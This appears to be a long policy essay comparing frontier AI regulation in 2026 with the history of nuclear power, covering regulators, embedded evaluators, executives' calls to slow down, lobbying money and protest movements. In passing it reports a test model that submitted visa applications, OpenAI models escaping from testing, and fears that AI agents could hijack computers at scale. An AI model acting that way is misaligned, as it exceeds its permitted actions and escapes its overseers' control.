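The White House's Super Intelligence Force is supposed to put the accord into practice. Trump did not explain what powers it would have when he announced it in October (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It will commission a study of AI's risks and build a system for companies to report hacks and other failures, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).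 Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what they could do to a company that ignored them. Companies might still comply because they want government contracts and good relations with the president.

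The European Commission's AI Office has the powers closest to the NRC's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also tighten some rules without a new law. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Unlike reactors, which need a license from the NRC, models don't need the Commission's approval before release.

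Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested many frontier models before their release and publishes research on how to test them. It is part of the government but not a regulator, and companies cooperate by choice.

| Body | How it examines a model | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | By agreement with the company | No |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Through companies' reports | It has announced no such power |
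| AI Office (EU) | By agreement or legal demand | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | By agreement with the company | No |

A body with expert staff but no legal powers can still prepare to use such powers later. If Congress passed an AI law after a disaster, it could give the new powers to people who had been testing models for years instead of starting an agency from nothing, much as the NRC could rely on its existing inspectors in 1979.

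### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out the terms: the four organisations work on agreed subjects and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

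In some ways these evaluators are better placed than INPO's inspectors to inform the public. They do not work for rival AI companies, and they can publish their findings, whereas INPO keeps its ratings secret. Someone who works inside a company every week may also notice problems that a visiting team would miss.

Outside evaluators of AI companies lack most of what made INPO effective, though. Every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, but an AI developer can decline to let evaluators in. INPO judges all plants by the same standards, so a chief executive can see who is doing worse. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under different agreements and give no common rating, so the two companies' leaders can't use one to see which company is more careful. Insurers also don't base premiums on the evaluators' reports.

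A new self-regulatory body could fill some of these gaps. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, expects the Super Intelligence Force to encourage one (Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*). He argues that nobody will trust six AI companies to define safety and judge themselves. Following the example of FINRA, which has thousands of members and includes public representatives on its board, he would bring in hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these participants could complain publicly or go to a government overseer.

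Rees's argument suggests that AI companies might accept such a body if they believed one company's accident would bring strict rules on all of them. But the utilities that founded INPO mostly had separate territories and did not compete for customers. If one AI company has an accident, its rivals could lose public trust but also gain its users. A shared duty to pay compensation, like the one reactor owners have, would give AI companies a stronger reason to watch each other.

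The evaluators also have no regulator in the United States to enforce their findings. At Peach Bottom, years of criticism from INPO achieved little until the NRC shut down the plant. If METR published an equally damning report about an Anthropic or OpenAI model, the company might act on it to protect its reputation, but no federal agency has clear authority to take the model out of use until the company fixes it.

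## Is the AI industry harder to regulate than the nuclear industry was?

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987, the owner could not avoid the order, because the plant was fixed in Pennsylvania and needed a federal licence to run. An AI company can run the same model in several countries, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it without the company. On the other hand, only a few companies can build a frontier model, whereas dozens of utilities owned American reactors.

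| Feature | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Which is easier to regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies to watch | Dozens of utilities in the US, one in France | A few developers | AI, compared with the US |
| Location | Plants can't move | Data centres can't move, but software can | Reactors |
| Permission | Licence needed before operation | No licence needed in the US | Reactors |
| Time from order to revenue | About ten years | Often under two years | Reactors |
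| Substitutes | Coal and gas | Older models and foreign ones | Reactors |
| Users | Customers who can't tell where their electricity comes from | More than a billion people who use AI directly | Reactors |
| New products | Designs last for decades | New models every few months | Reactors |

### One buyer in France, dozens in America

France began its main reactor programme in March 1974, a few months after the oil embargo. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), bought its reactors from a single manufacturer in series of nearly identical plants: 34 of about 900 megawatts, then 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450.

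American utilities chose among four reactor manufacturers, and each utility hired its own engineers to design the rest of the plant. Two plants with the same reactor could have different pipes, cables and control rooms, so regulators had to review each plant separately. Each review gave opponents another hearing.

Standard designs make safety rules cheaper to follow. A $20 million redesign of a cooling system costs $1 million per plant when 20 identical plants use it, but up to $20 million per plant when all 20 are different. French reactors were standardised but still became more expensive, so standardisation was not a complete answer to rising costs.

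It also means that the same fault can affect many plants. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in the pipes of one of its newest reactors and had to check others. In August 2022 more than half of its 56 reactors were shut down, some for these checks and repairs and others for ordinary maintenance. Regulators who find such a fault have to weigh the danger against the risk of power cuts.

State ownership made French reactors easy to regulate in one sense, since the government could instruct its own company. But the government had little reason to stop a programme it was paying for, and the safety authority was part of the government until 2006.

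Like the French nuclear industry, frontier AI has only a few developers, but they are private, competing companies, as in the American industry. Each developer serves the same few models to millions of customers, so both faults and corrections can reach all of them at once. An order to switch off a popular model would disrupt far more people than closing a reactor would.

### What can a regulator find and switch off?

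Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much power as a town. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the only machines that can print the finest patterns on them. A government that controls any of these companies can limit who trains large models. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but the restrictions are hard to enforce. AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether advanced chips had gone to China in breach of the restrictions.

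A finished model is much harder to control. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the leading private ones. If American regulators kept a company from releasing a model with a dangerous ability, an open-weight model might offer the same ability within a year. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, where American law does not apply. Americans can still download these models, whereas a reactor in China could not have supplied them with electricity.

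Military demand also protects AI from regulation more than it protected nuclear power stations. The United States kept its weapons plants and submarine reactors outside the NRC's licensing system, so a campaign against power stations did not threaten the military's facilities. But a frontier model that writes software for a bank can also be used to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers, so defence officials have a stake in the commercial product.

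### What does a delay cost?

American utilities were vulnerable because they borrowed for about ten years before a reactor earned anything. An AI developer can start earning from a model within weeks of finishing it, and its data centres take only a couple of years to build.

Delays are still expensive. If a company owns $10 billion of chips that will be obsolete in five years, the chips lose about $170 million in value each month, so leaving them idle for six months while a regulator examined a new model would waste $1 billion. But the company could use them to run models already on sale, whereas a reactor waiting for its licence has no other use.

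The main risk of a delay for an AI company is that rivals will overtake it. A rule that delays every developer equally removes most of that risk. Unlike a utility with its own territory, AI companies therefore have a reason to want rules that apply to everyone.

Rapid releases also make it hard to write specific tests into law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, by which time developers would have released several new models. A law that specified tests could be out of date before it took effect, so Congress would have to let an agency choose them, much as it let nuclear regulators decide what protection was adequate.

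### Who pays for a disaster?

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave reactor owners public insurance and capped total compensation for any one accident at $560 million. Victims of an accident that did $10 billion of damage would have received less than six cents per dollar lost, unless Congress voted them more. The cap has since risen to about $16 billion, mainly because every reactor owner must now contribute after a large accident. In 2024 Congress extended the act until 2065.

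A limit on liability makes safety rules more necessary, because the owner of a dangerous plant doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. The limit also gave nuclear companies something valuable in return for accepting close federal supervision.

AI companies have no such federal limit, as families have shown by suing over chatbot deaths. A developer could in principle owe the full cost of a catastrophe, but victims would have to prove that its model was responsible, and no company can pay more than it is worth. The law also doesn't require AI developers to insure against a catastrophe. Congress could offer them limited liability in exchange for licensing, but this would repeat the nuclear bargain, including its weakness.

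### An industry the economy depends on

At the start of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment. That equals about 2% of American economic output, though they spend some of it abroad. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) describes AI as a big driver of the American economy that helped it grow between July and September.

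American utilities were short of money when nuclear rules became stricter in the 1970s, but the largest AI companies have plenty. A government worried about a recession also has a reason to regulate them lightly.

After the November elections, politicians saw how investors could react to the prospect of AI regulation. Share prices rose on Wednesday 4 November, once it was clear who had won Congress. On Thursday they fell sharply, and NPR attributes the losses to fears that Democrats would regulate AI and restrict data centres. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). Nvidia lost about 9%, and the chip companies AMD and Micron lost about 17% each.

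Texas was a particular worry because its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised an immediate moratorium on new data-centre approvals. Mollman cites an estimate that the state has 27% of the country's planned capacity. Fears about building sites and safety rules affected the same shares on the same day, so the size of the fall doesn't measure how much investors thought a safety law would cost.

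The political shock was also brief. *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (Choe, 2026) reported that the market was almost back to its level before the fall within a week. Shares had been falling since early October, and AP attributes that longer decline mainly to doubts that AI will earn enough to justify the investment. On 1 December Nvidia was still about 34% below its October record. If those doubts prove right, AI construction could slow for economic reasons, as reactor construction did, whatever Congress decides.

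A fall in AI shares affects many voters, because AI companies make up a large part of most retirement funds. President Trump told Americans that the election result had cut their savings. Politicians who want strict rules will have to answer that argument each time the market drops.

### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and investors also tried to influence Congress through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor.

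Its main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

The two sides fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, but Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

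By autumn Leading the Future was in trouble. It reported no new donations between July and September. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected. The group even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Smaller pro-safety groups were growing, and one, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of spending.

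Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million.

The public figures don't account for all of the original $100 million, partly because of Brockman's withdrawn gift. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, adds that the group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

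AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes another $170 million of the $250 million reportedly spent by technology companies to the cryptocurrency industry, so reports that this spending lost most of the close races are misleading about AI. Republicans also lost in many places where AI money played no part, so Graham might have lost anyway. The money could not protect the industry's allies in a bad year for their party, but it may still help in an ordinary year, or when lobbyists work on the details of a bill that few voters read.

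Nuclear companies had a similar experience in California. In June 1976 voters rejected strict limits on reactors by about two to one after an expensive industry campaign. But the legislature had already passed its milder moratorium, partly as an alternative to the ballot measure, and the industry never got rid of it.

### Four executives ask to slow down

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of the four largest American AI developers endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in the morning. SpaceXAI head Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed soon afterwards. Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis called the direction correct that evening.

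Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and this could progress faster than people's ability to understand and control them. In the month the piece was published, Anthropic said AI led more than a quarter of its research and development work. The second reason is that OpenAI's models escaped from testing in July. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet by hijacking computers on a huge scale.

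The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with the government's support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Amodei does not want to halt training, and he thinks American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Altman said afterwards that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Such a limit would be hard to enforce, since nobody can observe how fast a company would have gone without it.

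Trump rejected the executives' appeal. Amodei proposed principles for a federal law in a second essay at the end of November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks this is too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last, and calls for a pause followed by negotiations with Beijing.

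### The lawsuit against slowing down

On 18 September, six days after the executives' statements, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that competitors are not allowed to agree to limit what they offer customers, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

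The subscribers' case depends on proving an agreement between the companies. Their evidence includes the public statements of 12 September and a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the pressure not to slow down alone. Executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily made a deal, and each company may slow down by its own choice. The subscribers accept that, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for a law. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

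Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that they could begin without waiting for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

Even if the suit fails, it gives cautious companies a reason to prefer legislation. If a law requires every developer to slow down, none of them needs an agreement with its rivals to do so. Nuclear utilities had less to fear from antitrust law when they set up their own inspectorate, because its standards did not reduce the supply of electricity.

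### Why would companies ask for rules?

The simplest explanation is that the executives are frightened. Amodei called for regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023, long before the election campaign. In September Altman said OpenAI would delay a very profitable public share sale until at least the following year because it had too much safety work to do. Some of their employees are even more worried. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before the essay, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work there, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of that above 10% within ten years.

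Trent draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. He thinks Anthropic uses fear as marketing and that slowing frontier AI development would keep competitors out. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

Rules can favour large companies. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.5% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 50% for one with revenue of $100 million. But California's SB 53 and the main bills in Congress put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a start-up would escape most of the cost. A limit on the pace of AI development would protect the leading companies better. It could preserve their advantage over American rivals, though it would also help Chinese and open-weight developers catch up.

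The companies may also want one federal law instead of many state laws. Altman welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", and OpenAI's president had helped to fund a campaign against state rules. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which funded the other side. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it doesn't choose.

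An executive can believe all of these things at once. A company's actions on a particular bill are better evidence of its motives than its essays. Self-interest would easily explain support for a weak law that overrides state laws, but would be a poor explanation for supporting a law that limits the company's own fastest work and leaves stricter state laws alone.

### Did nuclear companies ever do the same?

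Nuclear companies often asked the government for help, but the leading manufacturers and utilities do not seem to have asked it to slow construction on the grounds that reactors were dangerous. They wanted insurance in 1957, protection from state laws in the 1970s and more predictable licensing in the 1980s. The NRC partly granted the last request in 1989, when it created a single licence to build and run a plant and a way to approve standard designs in advance. The request for protection from state laws is a clear precedent for AI companies' wish for one federal standard.

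Warnings about nuclear power came from individuals instead. In February 1976 three General Electric engineers resigned, said nuclear power was too dangerous and joined the campaign for California's ballot measure. General Electric did not publicly agree with them, whereas Hubinger did publicly agree with Coxon.

The nuclear industry's own inspectorate is the nearest precedent for the offer to let evaluators into AI companies. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), argues that a serious mistake by one AI company would hurt the others, and that they could follow the nuclear industry, which "managed to self-regulate". That overstates what the utilities did alone, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut their plants.

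### Which nuclear lessons still apply?

Nuclear power's history of delay applies least well to AI, because a long hearing or a hostile county could ruin a utility but is unlikely to ruin an AI developer. National bans are also harder to copy for AI. Austria could do without reactors because it had other sources of electricity, and its decision still made sense even though its neighbours had reactors. A country that banned frontier training would still be affected by models from abroad.

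Lessons about safety rules apply better, and in some respects AI is easier to regulate. A regulator would have only a few developers to inspect, all dependent on a small group of chip suppliers and on data centres that are hard to hide. The industry is also divided. One leading company is helping to fund the campaign for stronger rules, whereas American reactor companies mostly stood together. But a nuclear regulator could order repairs years after a plant opened. An AI regulator could not fix every copy of an open-weight or stolen model, so it would have to inspect such models before release.

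## Does raising public alarm help those who want binding rules?

A regulator would need a law authorizing it to inspect AI models before release. People who want such a law disagree about whether frightening the public would help them get it. PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, thinks it would. The group works in more than fifteen countries and calls for an international treaty to halt the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Other advocates fear that a popular movement would end up demanding the wrong things.

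### The case for a movement

PauseAI argues that even politicians who accept that AI is dangerous may need public pressure before they act. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes imagine an expert who convinces a member of the European Parliament that AI could cause a catastrophe. She still does nothing, because her voters never write to her about it and her government wants the industry's investment. A better briefing wouldn't get her to act, but six months of letters from constituents might. The story has a basis in fact, since Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the Parliament, told PauseAI in February 2026 that she agreed with the group but needed more public support.

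Da Rui and Fournes also expect the best chance of a treaty to come suddenly, after a shocking event, and think only a movement with trained organisers could use it. Writers who draw lessons for AI from Three Mile Island give similar advice.

Some advocates add that modest requests have not won over the industry. AI companies fought even SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed. These advocates would rather demand a pause, so that a law requiring safety tests seems moderate by comparison.

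Researchers call it the radical flank effect when a radical group helps more moderate ones succeed. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, gives the example of Insulate Britain. The group annoyed the public by blocking major roads, but the lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue and helping more moderate groups change policy. Rogers warns that violence can instead discredit a whole movement.

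### Harrison's estimates

In 2023 the researcher Charlie Harrison tried to measure what protest had achieved. He looked for technologies that, like AI, had powerful companies or governments behind them and that people had tried to restrain. He left out electricity and most other general-purpose inventions because he thought the forces behind them were too different. For each case he estimated how much protests had changed the probability of the outcome.

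| Outcome | Difference made by protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards nuclear arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| First bans on ozone-destroying CFCs, 1970s | 5–25 |
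| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |

For example, if Germany would have had a 40% chance of closing its reactors without protests, Harrison's estimate means that protests raised it to between 50% and 70%.

Harrison spent only a few hours on each of these cases and warned that he might have misread the history. In his account of nuclear power, he wrongly claimed that Italy never introduced it. He also disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests.

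He studied genetically modified (GM) crops much more thoroughly, spending 70 to 80 hours on the literature and surveying six historians. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, just as a scandal broke over mad cow disease. A year later, scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither event had anything to do with GM food, but activists were already campaigning against it, and press coverage turned hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients. In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, and Europe still grows almost none.

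Harrison was fairly confident of this history but less sure what it meant for AI. European shoppers gained little from GM food and could easily buy something else, whereas many people use chatbots every day. GM crops also mattered little to national security. Harrison thought the main obstacle to an AI pause in 2023 was that hardly any politicians supported one. That has changed somewhat now that Sanders and Casar have put a pause into a bill.

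The estimates have more serious problems than haste. Harrison searched for technologies that had faced both protest and restraint, so his list can't show how often protest works. The French reactor programme and the Seabrook plant both went ahead despite large protests. Nobody has observed a Germany without an anti-nuclear movement, so both probabilities in each subtraction are his own judgement.

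Even a correct estimate of how much protests raised the probability of a phase-out would not establish whether the phase-out needed them. Let p₁ be the probability with protests and p₀ the probability without them. If protests never made the phase-out less likely, the chance that it needed them, given that it happened, is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. For a difference of 20 percentage points, that is 80% if p₁ was 25%, but only 21% if p₁ was 95%. So the same estimate could describe a phase-out that probably needed the protests or one that was already likely without them.

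The GM case also weakens the hope that alarm will produce sensible rules. One of the biggest successes on Harrison's list was a restriction that most experts think the danger did not justify. Most scientific bodies have found approved GM crops no riskier to eat than ordinary ones.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Harrison advised AI protesters to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, because people take to the streets out of anger at a company, not over complicated arguments about risk. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks this is how a movement would go wrong. He agrees that few people will march over the technical details of losing control of AI. A movement would therefore have to borrow complaints that already have many more supporters, about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology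 companies, and those supporters would then have a say in what it demanded.

Leicht thinks such drift is hard to resist in AI safety because the right policy keeps changing. A movement that had demanded that AI development stop at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand, and supporters often treat a change of demand as betrayal. Progress is also invisible, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits.

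Leicht also worries about advocates' reputation. Politicians take public concern about AI seriously partly because it looks spontaneous. If donors who care about AI safety pay to organise it, opponents can dismiss all of it as manufactured. A foolish or violent protest could embarrass the experts who work quietly with officials. He would rather support narrow groups, such as youth organisations or artists, that campaign on their own concerns.

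In *Press Play To Continue* (spring 2026), Leicht expects support for a pause to come from the left and right fringes, but not from the moderates whose votes it would need in Congress. Leicht thinks that if such a coalition did win, it would probably ban American construction, which is the easy part, and postpone the treaty that has to go with the ban. Leicht considers that outcome worse than no pause, because chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no influence.

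### What the organisers reply

Da Rui and Fournes accept that movements can drift, attract violence or turn against technology in general. To prevent this, PauseAI tries to hold its national groups to a charter and a code of conduct, and it can withdraw their right to use its name. It refuses to work with anyone who advocates violence. Its only demand is a pause under a treaty, and da Rui and Fournes say it never asks one country to stop alone.

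PauseAI US, a separate organisation, welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposals. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, used to work on environmental policy and told Transformer that AI must avoid the party divide that opened over climate change "at all costs". Intending to avoid that divide may not be enough, since climate campaigners did not mean to lose Republican support.

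*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* responds differently, arguing that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so people who worry about extinction should join it and steer it. It adds that Leicht assumes they will have just enough influence to do damage but too little to shape the result. Leicht answered that this is quite likely, because advocates could easily be strong enough to tie their cause to an unpopular movement but too weak to make it insist on a treaty.

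They also disagree about what to do instead. Leicht wants transparency first, then independent audits, then narrow laws to fix whatever the audits find. The reply asks what happens if an audit finds that a model is too dangerous to build. Leicht does not rule out going slower. The introduction to his interview in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* says a pause wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might. The dispute is therefore partly about whether there is time to wait for the audits' findings.

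### What happened in 2026

Leicht was largely right about borrowed grievances. On 20 October campaigners held a national walkout to "freeze" AI. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable promises to defend "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", with extinction last. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs about water and data centres.

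Some campaigners want to shift the debate away from superintelligence. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security expert Bruce Schneier urges organisers to fight concentrated corporate power and avoid "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence".

Legislation also mixes safety with other concerns. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the March 2026 bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts that Sanders is sincere but finds the bill's text more scattershot than that aim suggests, and notes that data centres also attract anger about electricity bills and the environment. The bill tries to address Leicht's worry about work moving abroad by banning exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws. Leicht doubts that this would hold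 for long, because other countries already have chips and could build their own supply chains.

The evidence on partisanship is mixed. Irreplaceable's partners include the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, which are unlikely to attract many Republicans. But The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes a coalition that runs from Sanders to the right-wing populist Steve Bannon and includes religious leaders and former Tea Party activists. Congress has so far split along party lines mainly over data centres.

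Even people on the same side of the safety debate have supported rival candidates. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that in a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam while a super PAC led by a prominent safety advocate backed her opponent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

There were also violent attacks, though nothing suggests that the main protest groups were behind them. In April somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house, and two days later two people shot at the house. *Tech bros, beware* (Naughton, 2026) adds that 13 gunshots woke a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a rezoning. A note on the doorstep read "No data centers". The attacks do not seem to have reduced public support for the cause much, since in September large majorities still wanted slower development and safety standards.

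Leicht looks less right about moderates. In March centrist Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data-centre moratorium within hours, and he concluded that this radical flank had no moderates to help. By December Congress had several milder bills to test frontier models and stop dangerous ones, one with a Republican sponsor. The radical flank effect would predict this, but in the meantime OpenAI's models had escaped from testing and the heads of the leading companies had asked to slow down. Either event could have led to the bills even without protests.

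The protests were also small. Da Rui and Fournes called a London march of 300 people the largest AI safety protest so far. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds joined another group's march on 5 December. Irreplaceable's model is the June 1982 rally, when a million people filled Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Even that rally did not win the freeze, although the United States and the Soviet Union agreed five years later to scrap a whole class of missiles.

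Money was less of a problem, as Gage counts $44.4 million from super PACs that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds, against $27.9 million from the industry's side. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, report that one of these groups, Tomorrow Together, won all six races it spent money on, but they think AI's effect on the congressional elections is unclear. In 2025 Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* listed what a movement needs: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political opportunity. The AI safety movement now has most of these, but still few people protest in the streets.

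The most effective alarm of 2026 came from industry insiders, including a researcher who resigned and chief executives who said they were worried. Irreplaceable's own page relies heavily on quotations from them. So far, organised protest has had little influence on the laws Congress is considering.

### Did closing reactors save lives?

Economists have estimated what happened after Germany and Japan shut reactors, and those estimates are one way to test whether public alarm leads to rules that fit the danger.

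Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records up to 2017 to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors Germany closed after Fukushima had kept running. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year. Those deaths accounted for more than 70% of it, which implies a value of around $8 million per life. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

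Germany burned less coal at the end of the decade than at the start, as wind and solar power grew. Some supporters of the phase-out cite this in reply, but Germany could have burned even less coal with the reactors still running. A better objection is that the study assumes wind and solar power would have grown just as much without the phase-out. If the promise to close reactors helped win support for renewable energy, the phase-out also prevented some pollution that the estimate leaves out.

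Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that Japan's nuclear shutdown raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions, because imported fuel replaced nuclear power. People heated their homes less, and at least 1,280 more died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. That figure covers 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, so the national total could be above 4,500 if other places responded the same way. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that government campaigns to save electricity also raised deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

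Neidell and colleagues conclude that the shutdown killed more people than the accident, but that depends on which deaths are attributed to the accident. Officials in Fukushima prefecture attribute more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's aftermath, many of them of elderly people who had to leave home. The government could also have prevented some of the cold-weather deaths by helping people with their electricity bills, so a shutdown need not be so deadly.

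### Dangers that are hard to price

The closures also prevented something, namely the chance of an accident. Suppose a severe accident costs €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one for every 10,000. Ten German reactors would then have a 0.1% chance of one each year, and closing them would save an average of

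0.001 × €200 billion = €200 million a year.

The phase-out cost 15 to 40 times as much. At these odds, it would be justified only if an accident cost €3 trillion to €8 trillion. The upper figure is nearly twice what the German economy produces in a year.

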